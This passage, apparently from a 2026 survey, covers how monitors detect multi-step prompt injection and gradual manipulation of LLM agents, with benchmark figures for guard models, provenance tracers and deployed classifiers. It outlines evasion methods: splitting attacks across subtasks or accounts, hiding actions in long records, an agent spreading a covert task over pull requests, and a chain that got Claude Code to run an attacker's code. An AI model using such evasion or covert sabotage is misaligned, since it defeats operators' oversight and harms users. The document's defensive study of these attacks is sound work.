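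The monitors were much worse at timing their alarms than at detecting attacks. The monitor that judged combined intent caught 95.6% of decomposition attacks, but its first alarm fell inside the window in only 16.6% of them. Almost all the badly timed alarms were early. Many came on the user's message just before the window opened, and when the researchers adjusted for this, the monitor did about as well as the one that judged actions, which scored 43.3%. The best monitor, which used extracted quotes, scored 49.5%. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test data. Choosing them on separate data lowered Gemma's results by about 12 percentage points on average.

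An early alarm can warn an operator of gradual manipulation before the agent acts, but it may be a mistake if the agent is about to refuse. The researchers copied the harmful records and changed each copy so that the agent refuses at the point where it first did harm in the original. With most of the models they tried, the monitors that judged actions still raised alarms on 28% to 48% of these copies.

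### ATBench and its false alarms

*ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test of final verdicts. It contains 1,000 synthetic trajectories, 503 safe and 497 unsafe, which average nine turns and 3,950 tokens. Five reviewers checked all the labels. The unsafe trajectories include malicious requests, injected instructions, corrupted tools and an agent's own errors, so only some involve manipulation by an outsider.

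GPT-5.4 achieved the highest F1 score, 76.7%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of unsafe runs that the judge catches). GPT-5.4's recall was 87.1%, so it caught about 433 of the 497 unsafe runs. Its precision was 68.5%, so it raised about 632 alarms in total. The other 199 alarms were on the 503 safe runs, a false-positive rate of about 40%.

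The same calculation for other judges shows how little F1 reveals about false alarms.

| Judge | Unsafe runs caught | False alarms on safe runs | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1% | 40% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.8% | 23% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.0% | 18% | 74.9% |
| AgentDoG, 4 billion parameters | 88.9% | 61% | 71.1% |
| A rule that flags every run | 100% | 100% | 66.4% |

Gemini 3 Flash is less than two points behind GPT-5.4 on F1 but raises fewer than half as many false alarms. A rule that flags every run gets an F1 of 66.4%, higher than several of the models tested.

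The 40% probably overstates false alarms on ordinary traffic. Li and colleagues built safe and unsafe versions of the same scenarios, and in many safe versions an attack is present but the agent resists it. A judge that reacts to the attack text will wrongly flag these, as the combined-intent monitor did. The prompt also required a one-word answer, so an operator has no score on which to set a threshold. Results also depend on the test setup. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) measured an F1 of 69.8% for GPT-5.4 on ATBench.

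Two popular guard models, Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3-Guard, caught few of the 497 unsafe runs. Llama Guard 3 caught 3.8%, or about 19 runs, and Qwen3-Guard caught 0.4%, or two runs. Their standard prompts ask for a verdict on only the last message, which in an unsafe run may be a polite report that the task is finished. The figures therefore reflect what happens when an operator uses a message classifier to audit whole runs, not how well the same models would do if they checked every step.

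ATBench includes some long-range dependencies. In its delayed-trigger cases, the agent obtains a permission or some data early on, and the harm comes when it relies on this later. GPT-5.4 judged 96% of one group of these cases correctly, and AgentDoG judged 98% correctly. If most of those cases are unsafe, a judge that flags too much would still score well on them. The cases also have a single designated moment when the agent goes wrong, and gradual persuasion may not have one.

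### AgentDoG, StepGuard and the unsafe step

AgentDoG comes in versions with 4, 7 and 8 billion parameters, small enough to run with little compute. Its developers fine-tuned ordinary language models on synthetic trajectories labeled safe or unsafe. A second set of labels records where the risk came from, how the agent failed and what harm resulted. The 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy was 92.8% on an earlier 500-run version of ATBench but 64.0% on the 1,000-run version. GPT-5.2's accuracy also fell, from 90.0% to 69.0%, so the new version is harder in general. AgentDoG's larger drop may partly reflect training on trajectories from the same generator that produced the earlier benchmark.

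AgentDoG defines a trajectory as unsafe if at least one of its steps is unsafe. Read literally, this definition excludes harm that arises only from the combination of steps, because a trajectory counts as safe if each step is harmless when considered alone.

In practice, people who label trajectories read each step in context. The payment to Zhang Wei, for example, is unsafe because of the earlier search result. They could likewise mark the command that copies a repository to an attacker's address, or the purchase of the $49.99 shirt. The definition can therefore cover an attack that is spread over many steps but leads to one decisive action.

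Labeling individual actions as safe or unsafe works badly when no single action is clearly unsafe. Suppose a series of slanted web pages leads an office agent to make 100 purchases, each $2 above the best price. Each $2 difference is easy to excuse, but together they cost the company $200. If the company considers a loss of more than $150 unacceptable, the 76th purchase crosses the limit, even though it is no worse than the first. Labeling only that purchase unsafe would be arbitrary, and labeling all 100 unsafe would teach a monitor to flag every slightly expensive order.

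Other projects have the same limitation. Zheng and colleagues discard any training scenario that doesn't have exactly one designated unsafe action. *DreamGuard* (2026) labels the earliest action that "independently crosses the safety boundary". *Agent MechSuits* (2026) acknowledges that every step of a malicious task may contribute to the attack, but it labels only the critical steps as harmful because labeling them all would make a detector less useful for deciding when to intervene. It warns that the remaining steps are not free of risk. A model trained on such labels might still recognize cumulative harm, but its training includes no examples of it.

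StepGuard, a 4-billion-parameter model, checks each proposed tool call against the record so far, before the call runs. For each unsafe training run, its developers create two safe versions with the same history. In one the agent refuses the risky action, and in the other it finds a safe way to continue. Because all three runs share the same history, the model can't learn to raise an alarm whenever the record contains attack text. The developers also add a benign run that uses the same tools, so that the model doesn't learn to treat the tools themselves as a warning sign.

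In tests on AgentDojo and AgentDyn, StepGuard reduced the average attack success rate by 77.3%, to about 5%, while the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed fell by only 2.8 percentage points. The loss in task completion was larger on AgentHarm, a benchmark of malicious requests, where it fell from 70.9% to 52.8%. Zheng and colleagues list longer workflows and adaptive attackers among the conditions they didn't test.

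Their results also suggest that judging a finished run and judging the next action are separate skills. AgentDoG averaged 74.1% accuracy on three collections of complete trajectories but only 52.5% on two collections of single actions in context. StepGuard, which was trained for both tasks, averaged 83.0% and 84.8%. The newer *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026) matches GPT-5.4 after training on only about 1,000 examples. Its developers use it to audit a run after the agent's tool calls have taken effect but before the agent delivers its final response.

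### Evidence outside the record

An attacker can also spread an attack over several records. In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) split 253 harmful tasks into an average of six subtasks each. When three guard models read the subtasks separately, each judged about 97% of them benign. If each subtask has an independent 3% chance of being flagged, a guard model would flag at least one subtask in about 17% of six-part attacks. A judge that read all six together might do much better, but the attacker can divide them among several accounts, or even several companies' models, so that no single judge receives them all.

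Some harm also leaves too little trace in the agent's messages and tool calls for a judge to detect it there. In *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World*, Setia and Neekhra (2026) compared a judge that read the trajectory with one that had read-only access to the environment and could inspect its resulting state. In two simulated environments, the trajectory judge found 53% of confirmed harms, and the two judges together found 94%. On a third benchmark the gain was smaller, from 67% to 77%. A single judge with access to both sources missed more harm than the judge that only inspected the environment.

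### Long records

ATBench's trajectories are far shorter than the records of coding agents, which often exceed 500,000 tokens. In *Classifier Context Rot*, Martin and Roger (2026) measured how well language models monitor records this long. In one test, they added an obviously dangerous command, such as one that sends the user's data to an outside address, to a clean record from the coding agent Claude Code. In another, they put clean activity before records in which an agent maliciously disables a firewall. They adjusted the prompts so that each monitor flagged fewer than 2% of clean records.

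Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often when 800,000 tokens of benign activity came first as they did in the original records. Actions in the middle of a record were the hardest to find. A model running without extended reasoning detected only 5% of attacks when there were 500,000 tokens before the attack and 100,000 after it. More reasoning usually helped.

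Martin and Roger didn't measure false alarms precisely at each length, so some of the extra misses may come from models becoming less likely to flag anything as the record grows. *Paranoid Monitors* found the opposite failure in simulated bank transfers. Beyond 30,000 tokens, standard monitors rated benign runs as more suspicious than malicious ones. An operator can't correct for length just by changing the threshold if the direction of the error depends on the model and the task.

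Checking more often improved detection in Martin and Roger's tests, because a dangerous action is easier to find when it is near the end of the text. Reminders to look for malicious actions, placed after every tool call, helped with the obvious commands but not with the subtler firewall attacks that had 300,000 tokens on each side. Fine-tuning GPT-4.1 on similar examples helped mainly with attacks that closely resembled the training data.

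All these attacks occupied a short section of the record. Martin and Roger did not test attacks spread over the whole length, which they suggest could be even harder to detect. Frequent checks may also help less against such attacks. If an attacker plants the first fragment at token 50,000 and the last at token 600,000, a check right after the last fragment still has to find the first one 550,000 tokens earlier.

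The effect of length also varies by model. Xu gave seven models two versions of the same run, along with a rule for comparing them, and lengthened the runs from 2 to 64 turns. Two of the models, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, lost up to 39 percentage points of accuracy. The other five held steady or improved by up to 9 points. Results on short runs did not predict which models would lose accuracy, so operators need to test a monitor on runs as long as those it will judge in use.

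These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may handle long records better. Pramod and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna, released in July 2026, as one of their monitors, but their conversations, like the phishing example, had dozens of messages rather than hundreds of thousands of tokens.

One way around the problem is to shorten what the judge reads. *Paranoid Monitors* has a model extract the relevant facts into a ledger and then judge only the ledger. In records of more than 50,000 tokens, this restored a clear gap between the scores of malicious and benign runs. Pramod and colleagues' quote extractor works in a similar way and had the best-timed alarms. A ledger could place distant fragments of an attack next to each other, but if the extractor drops a fragment because it looks harmless, the judge never reads it, and the method has the same difficulty as step-by-step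 detection.

In *Distributed Attacks in Persistent-State AI Control*, Hills, Caspary and Cooper Stickland (2026) tested a gradual attack in which the agent itself splits a covert task among several pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared codebase. According to Xu, these attacks could still evade monitors that were simply given more of the history. A monitor that tracked links between suspicious changes did considerably better. As part of an ensemble, it reduced the share of gradual attacks that escaped detection from 93% to 47%.

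## Monitors that trace where an instruction or data came from

A provenance monitor records the source of each piece of data in a trajectory, then checks whether content from an untrusted source led to a sensitive action. This check doesn't depend on the text looking suspicious. In the repository-theft example, the agent reads three ordinary remarks, and a running score barely rises because they have almost no score margin. A provenance monitor could still find that the repository address in the agent's final command came from an outsider's comment and that the user never mentioned it.

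Security engineers already trace data through ordinary programs with a technique called taint tracking. They label outside data as tainted, follow it through the program's memory and check whether it reaches a dangerous operation. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is harder with agents. A language model can rewrite tainted text until none of the original wording is left. The text can also change which tool the agent calls without appearing in the call, or stay in the agent's memory for days before it has any effect.

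### How CausalTrace builds and questions a graph

*Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks* (Mothukuri and Parizi, 2026) presents CausalTrace, a monitor that turns a trajectory into a graph of causes and effects. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to add a reaction to an issue on GitLab, a site for hosting code. The page contains hidden instructions to create a deploy token (a credential for accessing a repository) and send it to an attacker. The agent opens the settings and then the tokens page, creates the token, builds a web request and sends it, all of which developers do in normal work.

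CausalTrace first parses the trajectory into separate actions, then connects them with three types of link. The GitLab case suggests what each type would cover:

- *Data dependency*: the web request contains the token that an earlier step created.
- *Trust transfer*: the agent treats text from the issue page as if it were the user's instruction.
- *State enablement*: opening the tokens page makes it possible to create a token.

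Tracking state enablement helps detect attacks spread over many steps because an action such as opening a page may make the next step possible without passing any data to it. A monitor that followed only data would miss the link between the two steps.

The monitor then tests whether the harm would have happened without the outside content. Let X be 1 if the injected text reaches the agent and Y be 1 if the harmful action occurs. Both are 1 in the recorded run. CausalTrace treats the graph as a structural causal model, in which a rule determines each node from the nodes that point to it. It sets X to 0, an intervention written do(X = 0), and recomputes Y using the same rules. If Y becomes 0, the harm depended on the injection. Without the hidden text, the GitLab agent would presumably have added the reaction and stopped.

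Further checks look for signs that outside content has taken over the agent's decision, and a classifier combines the evidence into a verdict. CausalTrace then follows the links forward from the injection and backward from the harm to reconstruct the whole attack.

The test dataset, CausalBench, includes crowdsourced traces, existing agent benchmarks and runs with tools such as GitHub, Slack and Gmail. According to the abstract of *Causal Detection of Multi-Step LLM Agent Attacks*, CausalTrace outperformed detectors that examine only content and used very little language-model computation. The abstract calls the detection performance "strong" but gives no figures for detection rate, false-positive rate or computation.

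### Correct verdicts from faulty graphs

Cai and colleagues' monitor, NeuroTaint, audits a run after it has finished. For each sensitive tool call, it checks whether outside text reappears in the call, verbatim or with a similar meaning. If the text does not reappear, it uses a language model to judge whether the agent would have made the same call if a neutral placeholder had replaced the outside text.

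In a test of 400 scenarios, NeuroTaint flagged 187 of the 200 in which untrusted content reached or influenced a sensitive action, a detection rate of 93.5%. It also flagged 16 of the other 200, a false-positive rate of 8%. The audit added an average of 0.25 seconds per unit of execution, and each counterfactual question used about 457 tokens. When Claude Opus 4.6 reviewed the flagged cases, it dismissed all 16 false alarms but also dismissed 8 real ones.

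These results are good, but the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves, and NeuroTaint's counterfactual answer is a model's guess about what the agent would have done. Yao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *AgentTracer* that a monitor can detect an attack but misidentify its origin. NeuroTaint detected 98 of 100 attacks but located where the injection entered in only 40. Their own system, AgentTracer, located the entry point in 94, and six other methods located it in 43 to 76. Yao and colleagues rebuilt some of the competing methods from published descriptions, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage.

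AgentTracer infers links from the agent's written reasoning and marks those that depart from the user's request. In 100 clean runs, it wrongly marked 13 of 369 legitimate links, or 3.5%. At that rate, if errors were independent, about 83% of clean runs with 50 links would contain at least one wrongly marked link. False alarms would be rarer, because AgentTracer reports an injection only when marked links form an unbroken path from outside content to the harmful action.

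But missing links do more harm when a monitor requires an unbroken path. Suppose a monitor has a 95% chance of recovering each true link, independently of the others. It would recover a complete six-link chain 74% of the time but a complete 20-link chain only 36% of the time. The attacks in Yao and colleagues' comparison averaged four tool calls, so the results provide little evidence about chains that long.

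### Taking away one page at a time

Some monitors run counterfactual tests while the agent is still working. *CausalArmor* (2026) removes one piece of context at a time to measure whether the user's request or outside text is driving a sensitive action. The paper reports attack success near zero, with usefulness and speed close to those of an undefended agent. *AgentSentry* (2026) re-runs the agent at each tool result. *ExpGuard* (2026) does its replays before live work begins, using them to train a model that judges stored experience before the agent reuses it.

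Removing one source at a time should work well against an instruction split into fragments. If the agent needs all three remarks to steal the repository, removing any one of them prevents the theft, so the test flags all three.

Gradual persuasion can defeat the same test. Suppose an agent reads ten slanted pages, and any seven of them would have been enough to change its purchase. Whichever page the monitor removes, the other nine still lead to the same purchase, so the test flags none of them. Testing every combination of the ten pages would take 1,024 runs. A monitor could instead measure how much each page raises the probability of the purchase, but each increase might be small, and the monitor would again have to add up weak scores.

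### A shadow memory for long attacks

*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes ShadowMem, a monitor that uses written notes instead of a graph. The notes record what the user asked for, security-relevant facts, warning signs and similarities to known attacks. ShadowMem keeps these notes separate from the agent's own memory, an idea borrowed from the "shadow stack" in computer security, which is a protected copy of the addresses a program should return to.

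ShadowMem updates the notes at every turn, after the agent proposes an action but before the action runs. If m<sub>t</sub> is the state of the notes at turn t, s<sub>t−1</sub> is the previous turn and a<sub>t</sub> is the proposed action, then

m<sub>t</sub> = M(m<sub>t−1</sub>, s<sub>t−1</sub>) and verdict = J(a<sub>t</sub> | m<sub>t</sub>).

M writes the notes. J reads only the notes and the proposed action, then approves or blocks the action and gives the operator a reason. The same small language model, Qwen3-4B, serves as both M and J. In one attack, a user asks an agent to find a strategy document, look up a contact and email the document to that person. M first notes that the document is confidential, then that the contact works for a potential competitor, and J blocks the email.

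Wang and colleagues trained the model by rewarding notes that led to correct verdicts, both immediately and later. In this test, each turn of delay cut the reward to a quarter of its previous value, so a correct verdict five turns later counted for 0.1% as much as an immediate one. The training therefore did little to directly reward keeping a detail that becomes important only much later. But the results got worse when the researchers made the reward fade much more slowly.

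In the first test, malicious users split a harmful task into innocuous tool calls. Wang and colleagues knew of no other defense designed for this attack, so they compared ShadowMem with variants of itself.

| Monitor | Successful attacks | Benign tasks completed | Extra tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Trained judge that reads the full record | 16.7% | 77.8% | 12,900 |
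| ShadowMem without training | 0% | 0% | 7,300 |
| ShadowMem with training | 8.3% | 94.4% | 7,000 |

The untrained version stopped every attack by blocking everything. For the trained version, the paper reports task completion instead of a false-alarm rate. The undefended agent completed every benign task, so the 5.6% that the trained version didn't complete probably reflects false alarms. The data split leaves 18 benign tasks for testing, so 5.6% would be a single task, and the attack figures fit two successes in 24 attacks. With samples this small, the true rate of either false alarms or missed attacks could be as high as 27%.

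A second test placed injections in the content that agents read during banking and Slack tasks. The PI2 attack adapts its text to the run and inserts it over an average of 3.5 turns. The results in the table are averages over three agents.

| Defense | Successful PI2 attacks | Benign tasks completed without an attack | Extra tokens under PI2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 74.8% | 0 |
| PI-Detector, a per-step classifier | 18.5% | 26.1% | 1,100 |
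| MELON, which checks each proposed action | 45.8% | 69.4% | 6,000 |
| IPIGuard, which uses a graph of tool dependencies | 1.8% | 69.4% | 8,100 |
| ShadowMem | 0% | 73.0% | 2,800 |

Of these defenses, ShadowMem did best on both attacks and benign tasks, and it needed fewer resources than the other two that preserved most of the agent's usefulness. But the researchers trained it on half of the generated cases and tested it on the other half, so it had already seen the types of attack used in the test. They also found that an attacker who could read the notes did better against ShadowMem by inventing innocent explanations that nothing in the record contradicted.

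The longest attack lasted 24 turns. Wang and colleagues also excluded gradual changes to an agent's goal from the threats they studied, so their results don't cover the shopping agent.

### Restricting actions instead of raising alarms

Information-flow control attaches labels to data that determine what the agent may do with it. One label specifies who may see the data, and another how far to trust its source. Material derived from several inputs inherits the restrictions of all of them. In the design presented in *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), once part of an agent has read untrusted data, it can make only the tool calls that its new labels permit. The rule doesn't score the text, so an attacker gains nothing by using milder wording.

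FIDES, a well-known design of this kind, enforces both kinds of label while the agent runs, according to the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026). Cai and colleagues used it as a detector by counting any path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool as evidence of influence. It caught 98.5% of unsafe cases on InjecAgent, a benchmark of injection attacks. But on their own 400 scenarios, it caught 108 of the 200 real cases and raised false alarms on 106 of the other 200, which is about as good as guessing.

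The comparison is somewhat unfair because FIDES is meant to prevent actions, not to explain them afterwards. Still, the false alarms show the drawback of a strict rule. An agent that reads web pages and then writes a report always creates a path from an untrusted source to a sensitive tool. *Data Flow Control* (2026) warns that coarse restrictions on tools or data also block safe actions.

Tests of the restrictions themselves have been less informative. *Language-Based Agent Control* tested its own system and CaMeL, which keeps outside data from changing an agent's plan, against 105 attacks from AgentDojo. Every attack failed, even with enforcement turned off. The models themselves resisted the attacks, so the benchmark can't measure what the restrictions add.

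Labels can also miss indirect influence. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) points out that FIDES's confidentiality guarantee doesn't cover cases where data affects only which action the agent takes. If an agent sends an empty email only when a private medical test is positive, the email reveals the result without containing any private data.

### The shopping agent's legitimate sources

Mothukuri and Parizi expect no path from outside content to a sensitive action in a benign run. The shopping agent has such a path even when nobody attacks it. Sellers' pages determine which shirt it buys in both the clean run and the manipulated one, so the two graphs can have the same sources, links and final action. Asking what the agent would have done without the outside content doesn't separate the runs either, because without any product pages it would buy nothing in both.

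Tracing provenance can help with the cruder parts of the published attack. Some of the added text was disguised as a clarification from the user, and a monitor that traces the text to a product page can reject it. AgentTracer generalizes this rule. If a user writes "pay the bill in bill.txt", the file may supply the payee and the amount but may not add new tasks. Similarly, a product page could supply prices and sizes but not change the user's instruction to keep costs low.

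An operator could enforce this by splitting the agent into two models, a pattern that *Language-Based Agent Control* attributes to Simon Willison. One model reads the pages but has no tools, and the other has the tools but never sees untrusted text. If the first model could pass on only prices, sizes and colors, the praise for the premium line would never reach the second, which would pick the $13.71 shirt.

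This works because the user gave a simple criterion. If the user instead wants a shirt that will last, the agent needs to consider claims about durability. A seller's claim that premium shirts last three times longer is useful if true and manipulative if false, but its source is the same either way. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the same difficulty with agents that legitimately need to follow outside documentation. Provenance can show that ten favorable claims all came from one seller, which is a reason to give them less weight, but not whether they are true.

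### How paraphrases, summaries and memory erase sources

In ten of NeuroTaint's 13 misses, repeated paraphrasing or storage in memory had made the original text hard to recognize. Long-running agents routinely cause this problem because they summarize their history to save space. *Compaction Laundering* (2026) found that some coding agents lose track of who said what when they summarize, while agents that keep each message's role as structured data don't.

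This loss can occur without an attacker. *Silence Is Endorsement* (2026) tested whether an unverified claim that someone had authorized an action stayed marked as unverified. Ordinary summarizers dropped the marking in 10% to 13% of cases, and models that compress an agent's memory dropped it in 36% to 90%. A later monitor would then see the claim of authorization with no sign that it was unverified.

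A trusted intermediary can have the same effect. In *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026), a memory that gave web content little weight did not adopt a false claim from a web page. When the same claim arrived through a trusted tool, the attack succeeded every time. Keeping the claim labeled as web content when it passed through the tool reduced the success rate to zero, but the memory also rejected a correct update from the web because it gave web content so little weight.

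Data has to be labeled with its source before the agent summarizes it. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) found that filtering memories by source afterwards failed because the source information was already gone. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), a summary of two records keeps the restrictions of both. In a long run, however, a single untrusted page can make every later summary untrusted, and a strict rule would then block most of the agent's work. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that measure how much each source contributed, but someone would still have to decide how much influence is too much.

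Even an accurate record of what an agent retrieved from memory may not reveal an attack. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, found that successful attacks through poisoned memory required the agent to recall a stored fact before sending an email. In a follow-up with 4,360 runs on 13 models, Leong found the same sequence in 24.7% to 52.6% of benign runs, depending on how the agents used their memory. Adding information about the recipient again distinguished the attacks from benign runs.

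## What is known from deployed systems

Anthropic and OpenAI have described several monitors that run on live products. Some read a single tool result, while others read a whole session or hundreds of interactions from one account. The companies explain in useful detail how these monitors work, but they publish few error rates and no false-alarm rate per trajectory.

### Checks before an action runs

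Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* is the fullest public account of a monitor for agents. Claude Code is a coding agent that normally asks for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 93% of these requests and pay less attention to them over time. In auto mode, classifiers built on language models approve or deny the requests instead of the user.

In Anthropic's auto mode, one monitor scans each tool result for signs of injection before the agent reads it, and adds a warning if it finds any. Another, the transcript classifier, checks riskier actions, such as shell commands, before they run. File searches and edits inside the user's project skip this check. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool results and the agent's explanations from its input so that neither an attacker's text nor the agent's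 own arguments can sway the verdict.

This design suits the repository-theft example because the final command would send private files to an address the user never named. The default rules block that, however many innocuous remarks the instruction was spread across. The design would work poorly for the shopping agent, because the monitor would see the request to keep costs low and the $49.99 order, but not the search results that listed a shirt for $13.71.

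Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. A fast first stage blocked 8.5% of benign calls, and a slower second stage, which reviews only what the first one flags, cut this to 0.4%. Adding the second stage also raised the share of dangerous actions missed, from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its instructions, and from 1.8% to 5.7% on 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

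These rates are per action. If errors were independent, a 0.4% rate would cause at least one false alarm in about 18% of sessions with 50 benign calls. Auto mode makes this tolerable by returning the refusal to the agent, which usually finds another way to continue.

The 17% miss rate may be too low. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the sample excludes anything that nobody noticed. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarizes an outside stress test with far worse results. The test used server-maintenance tasks that varied in how specific the instructions were and how much damage a mistake could do. Across 253 actions, auto mode missed 81% of the dangerous ones and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. Judging from the counts, 51 of the 115 missed actions never reached the classifier, because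 auto mode allows some kinds of action without a check. The measured miss rate can therefore vary widely with which actions a test includes.

Auto mode also counts the classifier's refusals. After three in a row, or 20 in a session, it stops the agent and asks the user what to do. If no user is present, it ends the run. This guards against an agent that keeps trying to reach a forbidden result, but manipulation that stays below the refusal threshold at every step adds nothing to the count. CUSUM could add up the score margins from those steps.

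OpenAI says ChatGPT has a narrower check, called Safe Url, designed to detect when the assistant is about to send a third party information it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and tells the agent to try something else. Because the check applies to what leaves the conversation, it could work equally well whether one email or ten persuaded the agent. It doesn't cover a bad purchase that reveals no secrets. OpenAI also compares agents to customer service staff, whose refunds companies limit because they expect customers to deceive some employees. A spending limit on an agent likewise caps how much it can lose on bad purchases, but doesn't detect the gradual persuasion behind them.

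### Exchanges and whole accounts

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers guard its models against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An earlier version checked prompts and replies separately. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports that attackers got past it by scattering a forbidden question among harmless functions in a piece of code, then asking the model to put the question together. The newer version judges the reply in the context of the prompt while the model is still writing. The question often becomes recognizable as the model reassembles it.

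Within a single exchange, a classifier that reads both sides has the same advantage that a whole-trajectory judge has over a per-step classifier. In red-teaming, testers found 0.009 serious vulnerabilities per thousand attempts with this classifier, compared with 0.019 for the earlier design. These rates are based on only two vulnerabilities in one system and 13 in the other.

The current system also uses a running score. At each token of the reply, a small probe estimates harmfulness from the model's internal activations, and the system keeps a moving average of the estimates so that one stray high value doesn't trigger it. The average gives most weight to recent tokens, so weak evidence from much earlier fades instead of accumulating. The score therefore can't replace CUSUM over a long run.

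A stronger classifier reviews the exchange when the probe's score is high enough. The researchers ran this system in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, scoring live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without acting on it. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. Some of those flags may have been correct, so at most 0.05% of queries set off a false alarm.

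Cunningham and colleagues contrast this figure with the 0.38% increase in refusals reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which amounted to about 19 of 5,000 sampled conversations. That comparison probably exaggerates the progress, because the earlier figure counts conversations and the later one counts queries. When Cunningham and colleagues reset the threshold of a system of the earlier design, it refused 0.073% of production traffic. Gradual persuasion would also be harder to detect, because advertising is far more common on ordinary web pages than questions about nerve agents are in ordinary conversations.

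Anthropic also monitors for harm that appears only in aggregate. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes how the company watches accounts that use Claude to operate a computer. A request to click a button on a website might come from someone testing the site or from a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. The difference may show only in the account's overall activity.

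A language model first summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens. It then reads one user's summaries, which can number in the hundreds, and describes the overall pattern, citing typical interactions. Staff review the flagged accounts and can warn or ban the user. The monitor flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, although its instructions didn't specifically mention them.

Staff judged 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough to decide whether harm had occurred. Sumers and colleagues compared the account-level verdicts with human judgments but don't publish the error rates. Their monitor is designed to detect users who misuse an agent, whereas in the shopping example the user is the victim. The method could be adapted to summarize what an agent read on sellers' pages over many runs. But a summary might leave out mild praise, and the verdict would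 come after the purchase.

### Injections in the wild

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.2 billion URLs from the public web and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page per 100,000 URLs. A few recurring templates accounted for most of the injections. About 70% were in parts of the page that a browser doesn't display, such as comments in the code. The injections' aims included disrupting AI systems, manipulating reputations and protecting a site's content. In 5,200 controlled tests on 13 models, the highest rate of compliance with the injections was 8%, for smaller models that received the page as plain text.

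A scan that Google published in April 2026 found that most prompt injections were pranks, attempts to make AI assistants promote a business, or instructions meant to keep AI systems away. A small number tried to steal data, and these were less sophisticated than published research attacks. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google's first searches mainly returned articles about prompt injection, so it added a language model to judge the context and people to check the results. A monitor for an agent that reads security blogs would also have trouble telling such articles from real injections.

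The two scans reveal little about manipulation spread over many steps. Google looked for phrases such as "if you are an AI", which a seller writing a slanted product page has no reason to use. A collection of pages also can't show which ones an agent reads, in what order, or what it does next. The text that promotes a business is the closest match to gradual persuasion. An agent comparing ten shops might read several such texts from sellers who have never coordinated, and their combined effect could resemble a planned campaign.

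Documented attacks on deployed agents are mostly single injections or short chains. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find weaknesses in its browser agent. The attacker could steer the agent through harmful tasks lasting tens or hundreds of steps. But in the published example, one planted email makes the agent send a resignation letter to the user's CEO instead of writing an out-of-office reply. The steps in such attacks can all be the agent's own actions after a single injection, so their number isn't evidence of gradual influence.

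In *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger reports that he got Claude Code to run an attacker's code in auto mode through a chain of steps that each looked reasonable. He ran only small samples and doesn't give a general success rate. Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience backed by a best-effort classifier, and that users should rely on isolation and network controls for security.

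An evaluation commissioned by Anthropic found no successful injections against Claude Opus 5 in auto mode across 72 scenarios, each run ten times. If all 720 runs were independent, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true success rate of such attacks would be about 0.4%. If runs of the same scenario always had the same outcome, the limit would be about 4%. Neither limit applies to Rehberger's chain, which wasn't among the scenarios.

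These cases show that attacks made up of innocuous steps can work on deployed agents. None shows a real attacker slowly changing an agent's goal over dozens of steps. Such attacks may be rare because simpler ones take less effort, or they may happen without anyone noticing.

### Ten manipulated runs in a million

When attacks are rare, even a fairly accurate monitor is hard to use. Suppose a service runs one million trajectories a day and attackers manipulate ten of them. A monitor with a false-positive rate of 1% per trajectory raises about 10,000 false alarms a day and at most ten true ones, so at best about one alarm in a thousand is real. GPT-5.4 had a false-positive rate of roughly 40% on ATBench, which would give this service about 400,000 false alarms a day.

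The figure of ten is an assumption. It is close to the rate at which Khodayari and colleagues found pages with injections, but agents don't visit pages at random, and many injections neither succeed nor belong to an attack spread over many steps. Nobody has published a measured rate of such attacks in real traffic.

Reducing the false-alarm rate tenfold leaves about 1,000 false alarms, and a second-stage review can remove more of them. In Anthropic's tests of auto mode, the second stage cleared about 95% of the first stage's false alarms and kept about 89% of its correct detections. The table applies those proportions to whole trajectories and assumes a person spends five minutes on each remaining alarm.

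| Monitor | False alarms per day | True alarms, at most | Real share of alarms, at most | Hours of human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% false-alarm rate | 10,000 | 10 | 0.1% | 834 |
| 0.1% false-alarm rate | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | 84 |
| 1%, then second stage | 470 | 9 | 2% | 40 |
| 0.1%, then second stage | 47 | 9 | 16% | 5 |

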